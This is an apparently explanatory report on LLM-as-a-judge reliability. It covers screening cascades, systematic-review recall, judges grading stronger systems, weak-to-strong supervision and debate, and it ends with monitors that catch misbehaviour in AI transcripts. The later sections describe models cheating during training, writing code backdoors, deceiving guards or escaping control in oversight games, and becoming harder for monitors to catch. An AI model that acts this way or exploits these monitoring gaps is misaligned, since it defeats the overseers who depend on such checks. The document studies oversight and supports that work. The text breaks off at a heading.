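Nobody reviews the items a screener discards, so its TPR matters more than its FPR. Suppose a screener has a TPR of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.50, and reads 1,000 passages of which 300 are relevant. It forwards 644 passages, 294 relevant and 350 irrelevant. It discards the other 356, including 6 relevant ones. The table compares this screener with Judge A (TPR 0.8, FPR 0.2) and repeats the calculation for a collection with only 10 relevant passages.

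| Relevant passages in 1,000 | Judge | Passed on | Discarded | Relevant passages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Screener | 644 | 356 | 6 |
| 300 | Judge A | 380 | 620 | 60 |
| 10 | Screener | 505 | 495 | 0.2 |
| 10 | Judge A | 206 | 794 | 2 |

With 300 relevant passages, Judge A has the higher kappa (0.56 against 0.36) and the higher discrimination (0.60 against 0.48). But it misses ten times as many relevant passages, so choosing a screener by kappa or discrimination would mean choosing the wrong one.

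The share of discards that are correct is also a poor guide when relevant items are rare. With 10 relevant passages in 1,000, a program that discarded everything would be correct in 99% of its discards. The share of relevant items lost (1 − TPR) is a better measure.

A small model's decisions to discard items become unreliable when nearly all the items are relevant. Allegro's *Automating Search Relevance Assessment at Scale with LLM-as-a-Judge* describes how the Polish online marketplace labels products with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's cheaper models. In one test, people had judged only 4% of the 12,649 products irrelevant, and only 57% of the model's "irrelevant" labels were correct. The earlier finding that "non-relevant" labels are more trustworthy than "relevant" ones came from collections where most passages were non-relevant. Screening would also save Allegro little work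 here, because it could safely remove at most 4% of the products.

### What two stages cost and what they miss

In a two-stage cascade, the small model reads everything and the large model reads only what the small one passes on:

cost per item = small model's cost + share passed on × large model's cost

At the prices given earlier, GPT-6 Astra would grade 1,000 documents for about $10.50 and GPT-6 Luna for about $0.11. If Luna had the screener's error rates and 300 documents were relevant, it would pass on 644 documents, and the cascade would cost $0.11 + 0.644 × $10.50, or about $6.87. A free screener would save only 11 cents more, because nearly all the cost comes from grading the documents passed on. A screener that cost ten times as much as Luna but had an FPR of 0.25 would lower the total to about $5.97.

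Price per token can also overstate how much a small model saves. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* found that large commercial models could screen many abstracts in one request without a substantial loss of performance, which spreads the cost of the instructions across the abstracts. But when Allegro gave the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 ten products per request instead of one, its weighted kappa fell from 0.56 to between 0.34 and 0.37.

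If the two models make independent errors, the cascade's recall is the product of their true positive rates. With rates of 0.98 for the small model and 0.95 for the large one, recall is 0.93. If the large model would also have missed every item that the small model misses, recall is 0.95, the same as for the large model alone. A team that tests the small model against the large model's labels can easily overlook these shared misses, because the test won't count them as errors.

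Shared misses do more harm when the rule is to keep any item that either model accepts. If the models' errors were independent, that rule would miss 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, of relevant items. If the larger model also misses every item the small model misses, the rule misses 2%, no better than the small model alone.

The panels of judges described earlier shared many errors, and the judges in a cascade probably do too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that cheap and expensive judges grading work against written criteria are wrong on the same items. Its cascades matched the best LLM judge on seven sets of items, at 6% to 47% of that judge's cost.

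### How much recall a literature review needs

A systematic review gathers all the studies that bear on a research question. Researchers start with a broad search, and at least two of them then read every title and abstract to decide which papers to read in full. Any study they miss is left out of every later analysis. According to *A comprehensive systematic review dataset is a rich resource*, a search can return more than ten thousand publications, of which 3% on average are relevant.

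Researchers often aim for a recall of 95%, but the main review organisations have not made this a formal threshold in their shared guidance. Cochrane, which publishes medical reviews, and three similar bodies issued a joint statement, *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). It sets out principles, including human oversight and full reporting of any AI that makes or suggests judgements. Cochrane adds that AI must not compromise the rigour of a review.

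The recall that a review team can accept depends on who else reads the records. For *Literature horizon scan for new scientific data on plants, microorganisms and animals*, a 2026 survey of new genomic techniques, the European Food Safety Authority accepted a trained classifier with a recall just above 0.92. The classifier replaced only the second reviewer, and a person still read every record. Human reviewers also miss relevant records. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, the most sensitive human researcher found only 77.5% of those in a test set of 800.

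### Small and large models on the same reviews

*LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) tested models from several price tiers on the abstracts from two psychiatric reviews. Review 1 screened 821 abstracts and included 63 papers in the finished review, and Review 2 screened 7,741 and included 71. Recall here is the share of those included papers that the model kept. The discard rates are calculated from the published counts.

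| Model | Review 1: recall | Review 1: discarded | Review 2: recall | Review 2: discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 83% | 52% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 73% | 80% | 91% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98% | 61% | 14% or 44% | 98% or 95% |
| Claude Sonnet | 52% | 90% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Haiku | 86% | 64% | 34% | 97% |

On Review 1, the cheaper models from both companies had higher recall than the most expensive one because they discarded fewer items. On Review 2, GPT-5-mini again had higher recall than GPT-5. The paper reports GPT-5-nano's recall on that review as 14% in a table and 44% in the text, and either is too low for screening.

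The prompt's strictness probably explains much of GPT-5's low recall. The models were supposed to include an abstract only if it met every criterion, and abstracts often don't mention all of them. On Review 2, rewording the criteria to favour inclusion raised the recall of Grok 4 Fast, a cheap model from xAI, from 44% to 85%, and the number of abstracts passed on from 190 to 1,956.

Pairing two cheap models didn't solve the problem. Grok 4 Fast found 31 of the 71 papers alone, and still found 31 when GPT-5-nano could add papers. GPT-5-mini found 57 alone, but only 39 when paired with Grok 4 Fast. If GPT-5-mini had made the same decisions both times, the pair would have found at least 57, so either its decisions changed between runs or the figures contain an error.

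*SESR-Eval* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2025) used a much larger sample of 34,528 papers from 24 software engineering reviews, 12% of them relevant. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family and for Ministral 8B, the smallest open model in the study. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Recall | Passed on | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 20% | 0.49 |
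| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.43 | 9% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.81 | 52% | 0.33 |
| Ministral 8B | 1.00 | 99% | 0.01 |

Ministral 8B has perfect recall because it marks almost every paper as relevant, so it saves almost no work. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in the GPT-4.1 family, has the highest recall of the family but is the worst at separating relevant from irrelevant papers. GPT-4.1 separates them better, but its yes-or-no answers are too strict for screening. A more lenient cut-off would probably make it a better screener than nano.

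Huotala and colleagues advise against the two smallest models because of their poor overall performance. They consider a screener useful if its recall is above 0.95 and its precision is about 0.50, and no model met both conditions. The precision target seems too demanding. With 12% of papers relevant, a screener with a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.25 would still discard more than half of all the papers.

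Recall depended more on the review than on the model. Averaged over all nine models, it ranged from 0.28 on one review to 0.86 on another. Recall varied less in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, where researchers refined the prompts to prioritize recall. Across five reviews, Llama 3.1 had a recall of 90% to 100% and reduced the screening workload by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 reduced the workload by 76% to 99% but had a recall of 77% to 89%.

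Cost is a weak reason to choose a small model for screening, because even the larger model is cheap compared with a person's time. GPT-4.1 cost about $12 per review and GPT-4.1 nano about 50 cents. An expert would need about 34 hours to screen the papers for a review of average size, at the rate of 86 seconds per paper that Huotala and colleagues cite.

### What a recall figure can hide

Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, tested 22 open models with 1 to 123 billion parameters on a single review. They scored each by F2, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight:

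F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

When the prompt spelled out the criteria, the larger model usually scored higher. Llama 3.1 scored 0.61 with 8 billion parameters and 0.76 with 70 billion, and Gemma 3 scored 0.16 with 4 billion and 0.42 with 27 billion. Qwen3 was an exception, scoring 0.75 with 14 billion and 0.67 with 32 billion. The prompt could matter more than size. Adding the criteria raised Llama 3.3-70B's score from 0.25 to 0.79.

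Even F2 can favour the wrong screener. Zabaleta and Lin needed to miss as few relevant records as possible in their own review, so they combined votes from 15 model configurations and kept any record that enough of them accepted. On the test records, the combined vote had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.275, which gives an F2 of 0.65, well below Llama 3.3-70B's. The problem is worse with F1, which weights precision and recall equally. In *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, average recall over all prompts was 84%, but the prompts with the best F1 had a recall of 72%.

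The combined vote then screened 40,981 new records and discarded 36,816 of them, saving about 90% of the reading. People checked a random 500 of the discards and found 2 relevant ones, an error rate of 0.4%. If that rate held across all the discards, about 147 relevant records were lost. The researchers found 1,767 relevant records among those passed on, so the estimated recall is about 92%. With only two errors in the sample, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 99%.

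The cut-off score for keeping a record may need to change with each review. Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025), in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, asked three small models to rate records from 0 to 100. On a review of 21,116 records about antibiotic resistance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 99.7% of the relevant records but saved only 13% of the work, whether the cut-off was 25, 50 or 75. Gemma 2 9B with a cut-off of 50 saved 79% of the work but kept only 90% of the relevant records. Llama's best cut-offs on the study's three reviews were 65, 97 and 55, and people would have had to label some records to find them.

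A majority vote of the three models, with a cut-off of 50, kept every paper that people included after reading the full text. This is encouraging, but the reviews had only 18, 25 and 37 such papers. A screener that misses none of 25 papers could plausibly have a true recall as low as 89%.

Sciurti and colleagues also counted unusable replies as a rating of 0, so the software discarded those records. This affected only 0.1% to 0.3% of the two open models' replies, but a safer program would pass such records on.

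### Passing on only the uncertain items

A small model can also make the final decision on items it is confident are relevant or irrelevant, and pass on only the rest. *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 9,515 records from ten medical reviews. GPT-4.1-mini screened every record and stated its confidence from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1, which costs five times as much, then rescreened the 13% of records with confidence below 0.9. This works out to about a third of the cost of screening every record with GPT-4.1.

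The second stage raised average F1 only from 0.552 to 0.563. It can't recover a relevant paper that the small model, GPT-4.1-mini, rejects with confidence, and GPT-4.1-mini's recall averaged 0.64 over the ten reviews. On the review with the lowest recall, 0.29, the second stage raised F1 from 0.33 to 0.35. Liu and colleagues didn't run GPT-4.1 on all the records, so their results don't show how much less accurate the cascade was than GPT-4.1 alone.

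The method works only if confidence is lower on wrong answers than on right ones. In Godhwani and Benrimoh's study, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was larger for cheaper models. Measured against the human abstract screeners, the gap on the two reviews was 0.08 and 0.06 for GPT-5, 0.19 and 0.16 for GPT-5-mini, and 0.25 and 0.35 for GPT-5-nano.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested whether confidence could separate right verdicts from wrong ones when judges chose the better of two texts. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Each cell gives the result for chatbot answers first, then for summaries.

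| Judge | Stated confidence | Model's probability for its verdict | Simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.51 / 0.61 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.49 / 0.58 | 0.46 / 0.61 | 0.63 / 0.65 |

A model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether its judgment was reliable, even for the largest judge. In a method called simulated annotators, the researchers prompted the same model five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and used the agreement between the answers as the confidence. This improved the confidence estimates for every judge, but it takes five calls per item, and Mistral-7B's confidence remained a weak guide. These models are old. A newer small judge might do better, but a buyer would have to test it.

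Jung and colleagues also tested each judge's cut-off on 500 items labelled by people instead of guessing it. They lowered the cut-off step by step for as long as they could be statistically confident that disagreement with people stayed below a chosen limit. On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, a cascade of the three judges met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. It left 44% of the items undecided, and Mistral-7B decided 28% of the rest. A cascade that relied on the models' confidence without testing it never met the target. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) found the same problem with GPT-4 alone, which missed an 85% target in every trial on two of four datasets.

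The confidence signal can also come from a separate model. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (Rahgozar and Mortezaagha, 2026) tested this on eight reviews of drug classes by giving an LLM screener the output of a small trained classifier. This increased the work saved at 95% recall by five percentage points and the token cost by 28%. Showing the classifier's output only for borderline records kept most of the benefit at almost no extra cost.

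A screener's cut-off has to limit the share of relevant items that the model discards. A target for overall agreement, like the one Jung and colleagues used, does not ensure this, because a model that confidently discards everything can meet it when relevant items are rare. Setting the cut-off therefore requires a sample with enough relevant items to measure the share discarded.

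## Can a judge assess systems more capable than itself?

A judge can sometimes rank systems more capable than itself. It does best when checking an answer takes less skill than finding one, or when its mistakes are unrelated to the systems' mistakes. If it has to work out the answers itself and shares mistakes with some of the systems, it can rank a better system below a worse one.

### When the judge writes the answer key

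Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that nobody should build a TREC-style test collection from a model's labels. A perfect score means full agreement with the answer key. If the key comes from a model, a system that is right where the model was wrong loses points, so the test can't measure performance above the model's own.

Suppose a test has ten true-or-false questions. The judge answers questions 1 to 8 correctly and 9 and 10 incorrectly, and its answers become the answer key.

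| System | Correct answers | Score from the judge's key |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the judge's answers | 8 | 10 |
| Also gets question 9 right | 9 | 9 |
| Gets everything right | 10 | 8 |
| Gets 9 and 10 right but 7 and 8 wrong | 8 | 6 |

The key exactly reverses the order of the first three systems. The last system is as accurate as the judge but ranks lowest because it makes mistakes on different questions. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the reversal always happens on two-option questions if every system is right wherever the judge is right, because each system's score is then the judge's accuracy plus the system's own error rate.

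If the judge's mistakes were unrelated to the systems' mistakes, the ranking would still be correct, as it was with Judges A and B. Dorner and colleagues simulated such a judge on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It was right on only 60% of the questions and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random, yet it ranked the models almost perfectly. Llama-3-70B gets 79% of the questions right, but it ranked the ten leading models badly out of order.

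Soboroff predicts that a new model will score below an older one when the older model's labels are used as the answer key. This prediction is too strong as a general rule, because it depends on the systems sharing mistakes with the judge. It is most convincing when some of the systems use the judge as a component, as in Clarke and Dietz's TREC entry.

A judge with a high agreement rate can still rank systems in the wrong order. If it judges 90% of each system's answers correctly, it could overrate one system by 10 percentage points and underrate another by 10. Only a true gap of more than 20 points would then guarantee the correct order. Leading models often differ by a few points, so a guarantee would require agreement above 99%. Most judges will do better than this worst case.

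Human labels also set a ceiling on measured performance, so GPT-4o lost credit for its grade on the Thai flag passage. Soboroff accepts this limit, arguing that human performance is the right ideal because search systems are meant to extend people's ability to understand documents.

### When checking is easier than answering

The judge in the example had to answer each question before it could mark anyone else's answer. For many other tasks, a judge can check an answer without first working it out. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them.

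A judge may also have information that the systems lack. With an answer key, a judge with 4 billion parameters could mark answers almost as well as one with 14 billion. Soboroff makes a similar exception for a judge trained on human labels for the test queries. Gienapp and colleagues' classifiers, one for each query, are judges of this kind.

The judge loses its advantage if checking an answer well takes the same knowledge as producing a good one. Soboroff thinks search is like this, because a ranking system also has to decide which documents are relevant. Anyone with a better judge could use it as the search engine. One weakness in this argument is that a judge too slow for live search can still be better than the live systems it grades. But teams in a research contest can usually run the same slow model, so the judge has no advantage over their systems.

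Some errors are also easier to check for than others. A judge can tell from one failed test that a program is faulty, but can't be sure the program is correct even after it passes a hundred. A judge can compare each sentence of a summary with the source, but it has to understand the whole source to notice an important omission.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

People can correct a judge's bias by labelling a small random sample. Suppose a judge marks 10,000 of a model's answers and passes 78% of them. People mark another 100 and pass 70%, while the judge passes 80% of the same 100. The judge's pass rate was 10 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 68%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, is right on average whatever the judge's biases are. The correction is noisy, though, because it is based on 100 answers.

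Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much the judge can help. If it is no more accurate than the model it judges, then adding any number of its marks is worth at most a doubling of the human labels. In other words, it saves at most half of them. The theorem assumes that:

- people and the judge mark each answer right or wrong, and the human marks are correct
- people label a random sample of the answers
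- the estimate must be right on average whatever errors the judge makes, so nobody can reuse error rates measured on a different model
- the judge's marks are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are

The last assumption is reasonable when judging is about as hard as answering.

The proof has two parts. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the judge's marks and the human marks. With unlimited marks from the judge, the best weighted form of prediction-powered inference has a variance 1 − ρ² times that of the human labels alone. Variance is inversely proportional to sample size, so the judge multiplies the effective number of human labels by:

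gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, shows that no other unbiased method does better.

The last step is to show that ρ² is at most 1/2. Dorner and colleagues hold the model's accuracy and the judge's agreement rate, x, fixed and vary how the judge's errors divide between passing wrong answers and failing right ones. The correlation is strongest at one of the two extremes. If the judge passes every wrong answer, ρ² is at most 1/9. If it fails every wrong answer, ρ² is at most 1/4 for x up to two thirds. Above that, it is at most (2x − 1) / (2x), which approaches 1/2 as x approaches 1.

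For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge grades 90% of those answers correctly. Even if the judge marks every wrong answer as wrong, it must also mark an equal number of right answers as wrong, so half of its "wrong" marks are mistakes. This example is the best case in the table, which shows how many human labels are needed with a judge to match the precision of 1,000 human labels without one.

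| Judge | Agreement with people | ρ² | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible with 90% agreement | 0.90 | 0.44 | 556 |
| Judge A | 0.80 | 0.17 | 832 |
| Judge B | 0.76 | 0.02 | 979 |

Judge B agrees with people almost as often as Judge A does, but it barely reduces the number of labels needed. On two-option questions, if the model is right wherever the judge is right, even the best judge reduces that number by only 11%.

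In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the gain stayed below two except when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU it was often far below two. The exception is consistent with the theory, in which the limit rises from 2 to 20 if the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model it judges. Replacing most of the human labels therefore requires a judge that is much better than the model, or a task that is much easier to judge than to do.

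The theorem concerns estimates that stay correct however the judge treats each model. A team that assumed equal error rates for all systems could rank them without human labels, but would need labels to test that assumption. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that comparing two corrected scores is more fragile than estimating one, because the correction may suit one model better than the other. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds a similar limit for judges that choose between two items. From the choices alone, nobody can separate an item's quality from the judge's preference for, say, longer answers. An evaluator can use a few trusted labels to test an assumption about that preference or, if they control how the items are presented, design paired comparisons that separate it from quality.

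### When models make the same mistakes

Two judges can agree more often and yet have less reliable shared verdicts. Suppose each marks 80% of answers correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of the answers, and 94% of those shared verdicts are right. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every answer, but only 80% of the shared verdicts are right.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduce a measure of shared mistakes called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

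CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but the expected agreement comes from the two models' accuracies. For multiple-choice questions with k options, and accuracies a₁ and a₂:

expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

The last term covers cases where both models happen to choose the same wrong option. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions should agree on about 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A value of 0 means they are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy. The full version uses the probabilities each model gives to the options, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

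Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. The researchers measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The link remained after they controlled for accuracy, a necessary check because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges.

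| Judge family | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters) | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion) | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The figures are correlations between similarity and score at equal accuracy. They are lower for the larger judge in two of the three families but don't disappear. A large judge can evidently favour a small, weaker model from its own family over a stronger one from another family. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter model in its family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model got 41% of the multiple-choice versions right and the Llama model 51%.

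The researchers also compared 130 models on two benchmarks and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, a larger judge will make fewer errors than a small one, but a larger share of its errors will match those of the systems it judges. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend. When the official answer is wrong, strong models tend to agree on the right one, and the benchmark counts this as a shared mistake.

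Models can agree with each other much more than they do with people. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open models, with 7 to 141 billion parameters, as judges of counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hate speech. In one task, the models compared two replies to the same hateful message and decided which was more coherent, or called a tie. OLMo 2 32B had a kappa of 0.764 with Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.214 with experts.

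On this task, larger models agreed with OLMo much more than smaller models did, but with the experts only slightly more. OLMo's average kappa was 0.44 with the models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 0.72 with those of 70 billion or more. The same two groups' average kappas with the experts were 0.16 and 0.21. Validating a small judge against a large one here would have made the small judge seem far more reliable than it was.

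The low agreement with experts may partly come from how the researchers built the reference labels. The experts scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these scores into pairwise labels. Since 95% of the coherence scores were 1 or 2, half of the 450 pairs were ties. If the models rarely called ties, they would agree with one another and differ from the experts even where they had noticed a real difference. When OLMo also scored each reply separately and its scores were converted in the same way, its kappa with the experts rose to 0.284, still far below 0.764. The gap was even wider on whether a reply was usable without editing. With a prompt that listed detailed criteria, OLMo had a kappa of 0.746 with Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.007 with the experts.

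### What have weak supervisors achieved?

A weak model can help to train a stronger one even when its labels contain many mistakes. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained a small model on a task, then used its labels to train a larger one, which often became more accurate than the small model. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation. The usual explanation is that the larger model already has much of the relevant knowledge, and the labels mainly indicate which task to perform.

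Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 language tasks. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor, trained on the task | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The student trained on the supervisor's labels closed almost half of the performance gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels. It gained more on tasks where it and the supervisor had initially made different mistakes. The supervisor's labels sometimes gave the student knowledge it lacked. It correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong.

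The student outperformed its supervisor, but this doesn't show that the supervisor could have evaluated it. The researchers needed correct labels to measure the improvement. If they had scored the student against the supervisor's labels, every supervisor mistake the student corrected would have counted as an error.

Another approach is debate, in which two strong models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. Each debater is meant to expose flaws that the judge would miss. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate gave better results than consultancy, and found some evidence that the judge became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. But debate was not significantly better than having the judge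 answer directly, without the article that the questions were about. Consultancy was also a weak baseline, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that asking one chatbot a question and deciding whether to accept its answer is closer to consultancy than to debate. In earlier experiments, human judges made many of their errors under consultancy because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate has a related weakness, since a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that nobody can find the flaw. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work from 2025 on when debate stays reliable despite such arguments. The results are mathematical guarantees under stated conditions, so they don't show how well a particular small judge will perform.

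Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap in ability. They had models play games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping control. Each model received separate ratings as guard and as opponent, on the Elo scale used in chess:

probability that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating) / 400))

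The researchers then related these ratings to each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbot answers. The last column of the table gives the estimated success rate when the strongest opponent's general rating is 400 points above the initial guard's.

| Game | The guard's task | As models became stronger | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side | Guards improved, debaters didn't | 51.7% |
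| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | Both improved, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | Both improved, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Guards improved, opponents hardly did | 9.4% |

The rates are hard to compare between games. A judge that guessed between two answers would be right in half of its debates, so 51.7% is only slightly better than chance. The steep improvement of opponents in Backdoor Code seems to come from stronger models writing working backdoors more often, since those backdoors were no harder to detect.

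These success rates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Each step spans a smaller capability gap, but every step has to succeed. Suppose game ratings rise point for point with general ratings, and a guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. Against an opponent 400 points more capable, it wins 50% of the time in a single step. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the overall success rate falls to 52%. If the guard has no initial advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps both succeed 6% of the time. Nesting therefore helps only when the task already favours the guard. The calculation also assumes that a model that passes one check can be trusted to carry out the next.

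## How well do small models monitor stronger ones?

A weaker model can catch most of a stronger one's misbehaviour if the stronger model's written reasoning shows what it is doing. In a test by OpenAI, GPT-4o caught 95% of two kinds of cheating by a more capable model, while the cheaper GPT-4o-mini caught 12%. Both kinds of cheating were very common, but when misbehaviour is rare, even a fairly accurate monitor can raise more false alarms than people have time to review.

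### What carries over from search

A monitor usually reads transcripts, which record what an AI system wrote and did on one task, sometimes including its chain of thought. True and false positive rates mean the same for transcripts as for passages, and the prompt probably matters as much. The main difference is that a monitor doesn't benefit from averaging, because someone has to act on each verdict separately. FLAN-T5-large would therefore be nearly useless as a monitor, even though its poor labels still put most search systems in the right order.

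Averaging does help when a system repeats the same misbehaviour. A model in training may use one trick thousands of times, and its developers need to catch it only once to start fixing the problem. If a monitor catches 12% of cases and its misses are independent, it has a 99% chance of catching at least one of 36 cases. The misses are probably not independent, because the cases resemble one another, so the monitor would need more cases to reach 99%. If an agent copies a password file once, the same monitor has a 12% chance of catching it.

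Comparing two versions of a model is like ranking systems on a leaderboard, and differences in the monitor's error rates between versions can reverse the result. Suppose both versions misbehave in 2% of transcripts, but the new one is harder to catch, so the monitor's true positive rate (TPR) falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The monitor then correctly flags 1.6% of the old version's transcripts and 1.0% of the new one's. The new version looks safer, although it misbehaves just as often.

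### When misbehaviour is rare

Suppose two judges each read 100,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain misbehaviour, and a person then spends five minutes checking each alarm. Both judges have a true positive rate of 0.8, but Judge A has a false positive rate of 0.2 and Judge B has one of 0.6.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts caught | 80 | 80 |
| Bad transcripts missed | 20 | 20 |
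| False alarms | 19,980 | 59,940 |
| Alarms per bad transcript caught | 251 | 750 |
| Time to check all alarms | 1,672 hours | 5,002 hours |

Judge A's alarms are still worth something. Someone who read 20,060 transcripts at random, the same number that Judge A flags, would find only about 20 bad ones instead of 80. For Judge B the comparison is 60 against 80, so its alarms are little better than a random sample. The general rule is:

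real alarms / false alarms = (TPR / FPR) × (bad transcripts / harmless transcripts)

If one transcript in 1,000 is bad, a monitor's TPR must be about 1,000 times its FPR for half of its alarms to be real. A monitor with a TPR of 80% would therefore need an FPR of 0.08%, which is 1/250 of Judge A's.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes a monitor at OpenAI that looked for signs that a model knew it was in training. It flagged only a few hundred samples over the whole training run, and most of those were false positives. The first version flagged harmless phrases in which the model called itself ChatGPT.

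Many false alarms can also hide a decline in the monitor's performance. If Judge A's TPR fell from 0.8 to 0.5 because a company had switched to a more capable system, the number of alarms would fall only from 20,060 to 20,030, a change too small for anyone to notice from the count.

### Comparing monitors at the same false positive rate

Judges A and B catch the same number of bad transcripts, so they look equally good on TPR alone. Discrimination (0.6 against 0.2) shows that Judge A is better, but at false positive rates that no team could handle. A more useful comparison fixes the FPR at a level reviewers can manage and measures how many bad transcripts each monitor catches.

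Measuring a monitor's true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) requires the monitor to give a score, such as the probability that a transcript contains misbehaviour, instead of a yes or no. Evaluators run the monitor on transcripts known to be harmless and set a threshold so that, say, 1% of them score above it. They then run it on transcripts known to contain misbehaviour. The share of these that scores above the threshold is the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

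The next table applies this to the same 100,000 transcripts. It assumes each judge's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless transcripts and one for bad ones, and that the error rates above come from one possible threshold.

| FPR | False alarms | Judge A catches | Judge B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,980 | 80 | 40 |
| 5% | 4,995 | 52 | 15 |
| 1% | 999 | 26 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8 | 1 |

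At an FPR of 1%, Judge A catches about six times as many bad transcripts as Judge B. People would need 85 hours to check its alarms instead of 1,672, but it now misses 74 of the 100 bad transcripts. A more expensive model could check the alarms from a looser threshold before people see them, as in screening cascades, provided it doesn't dismiss the same bad transcripts.

Comparing models at the same FPR also prevents a lenient or strict threshold from being mistaken for skill. For example, when screening software engineering papers, GPT-4.1 nano had higher recall than GPT-4.1 because it was more lenient. Its recall would probably have been lower than GPT-4.1's at an equal FPR.

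Teams often adjust a monitor until the number of false alarms is tolerable, then estimate what it misses. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with a monitor that looked for cheating in its tests of AI models. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

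### Three sizes of monitor

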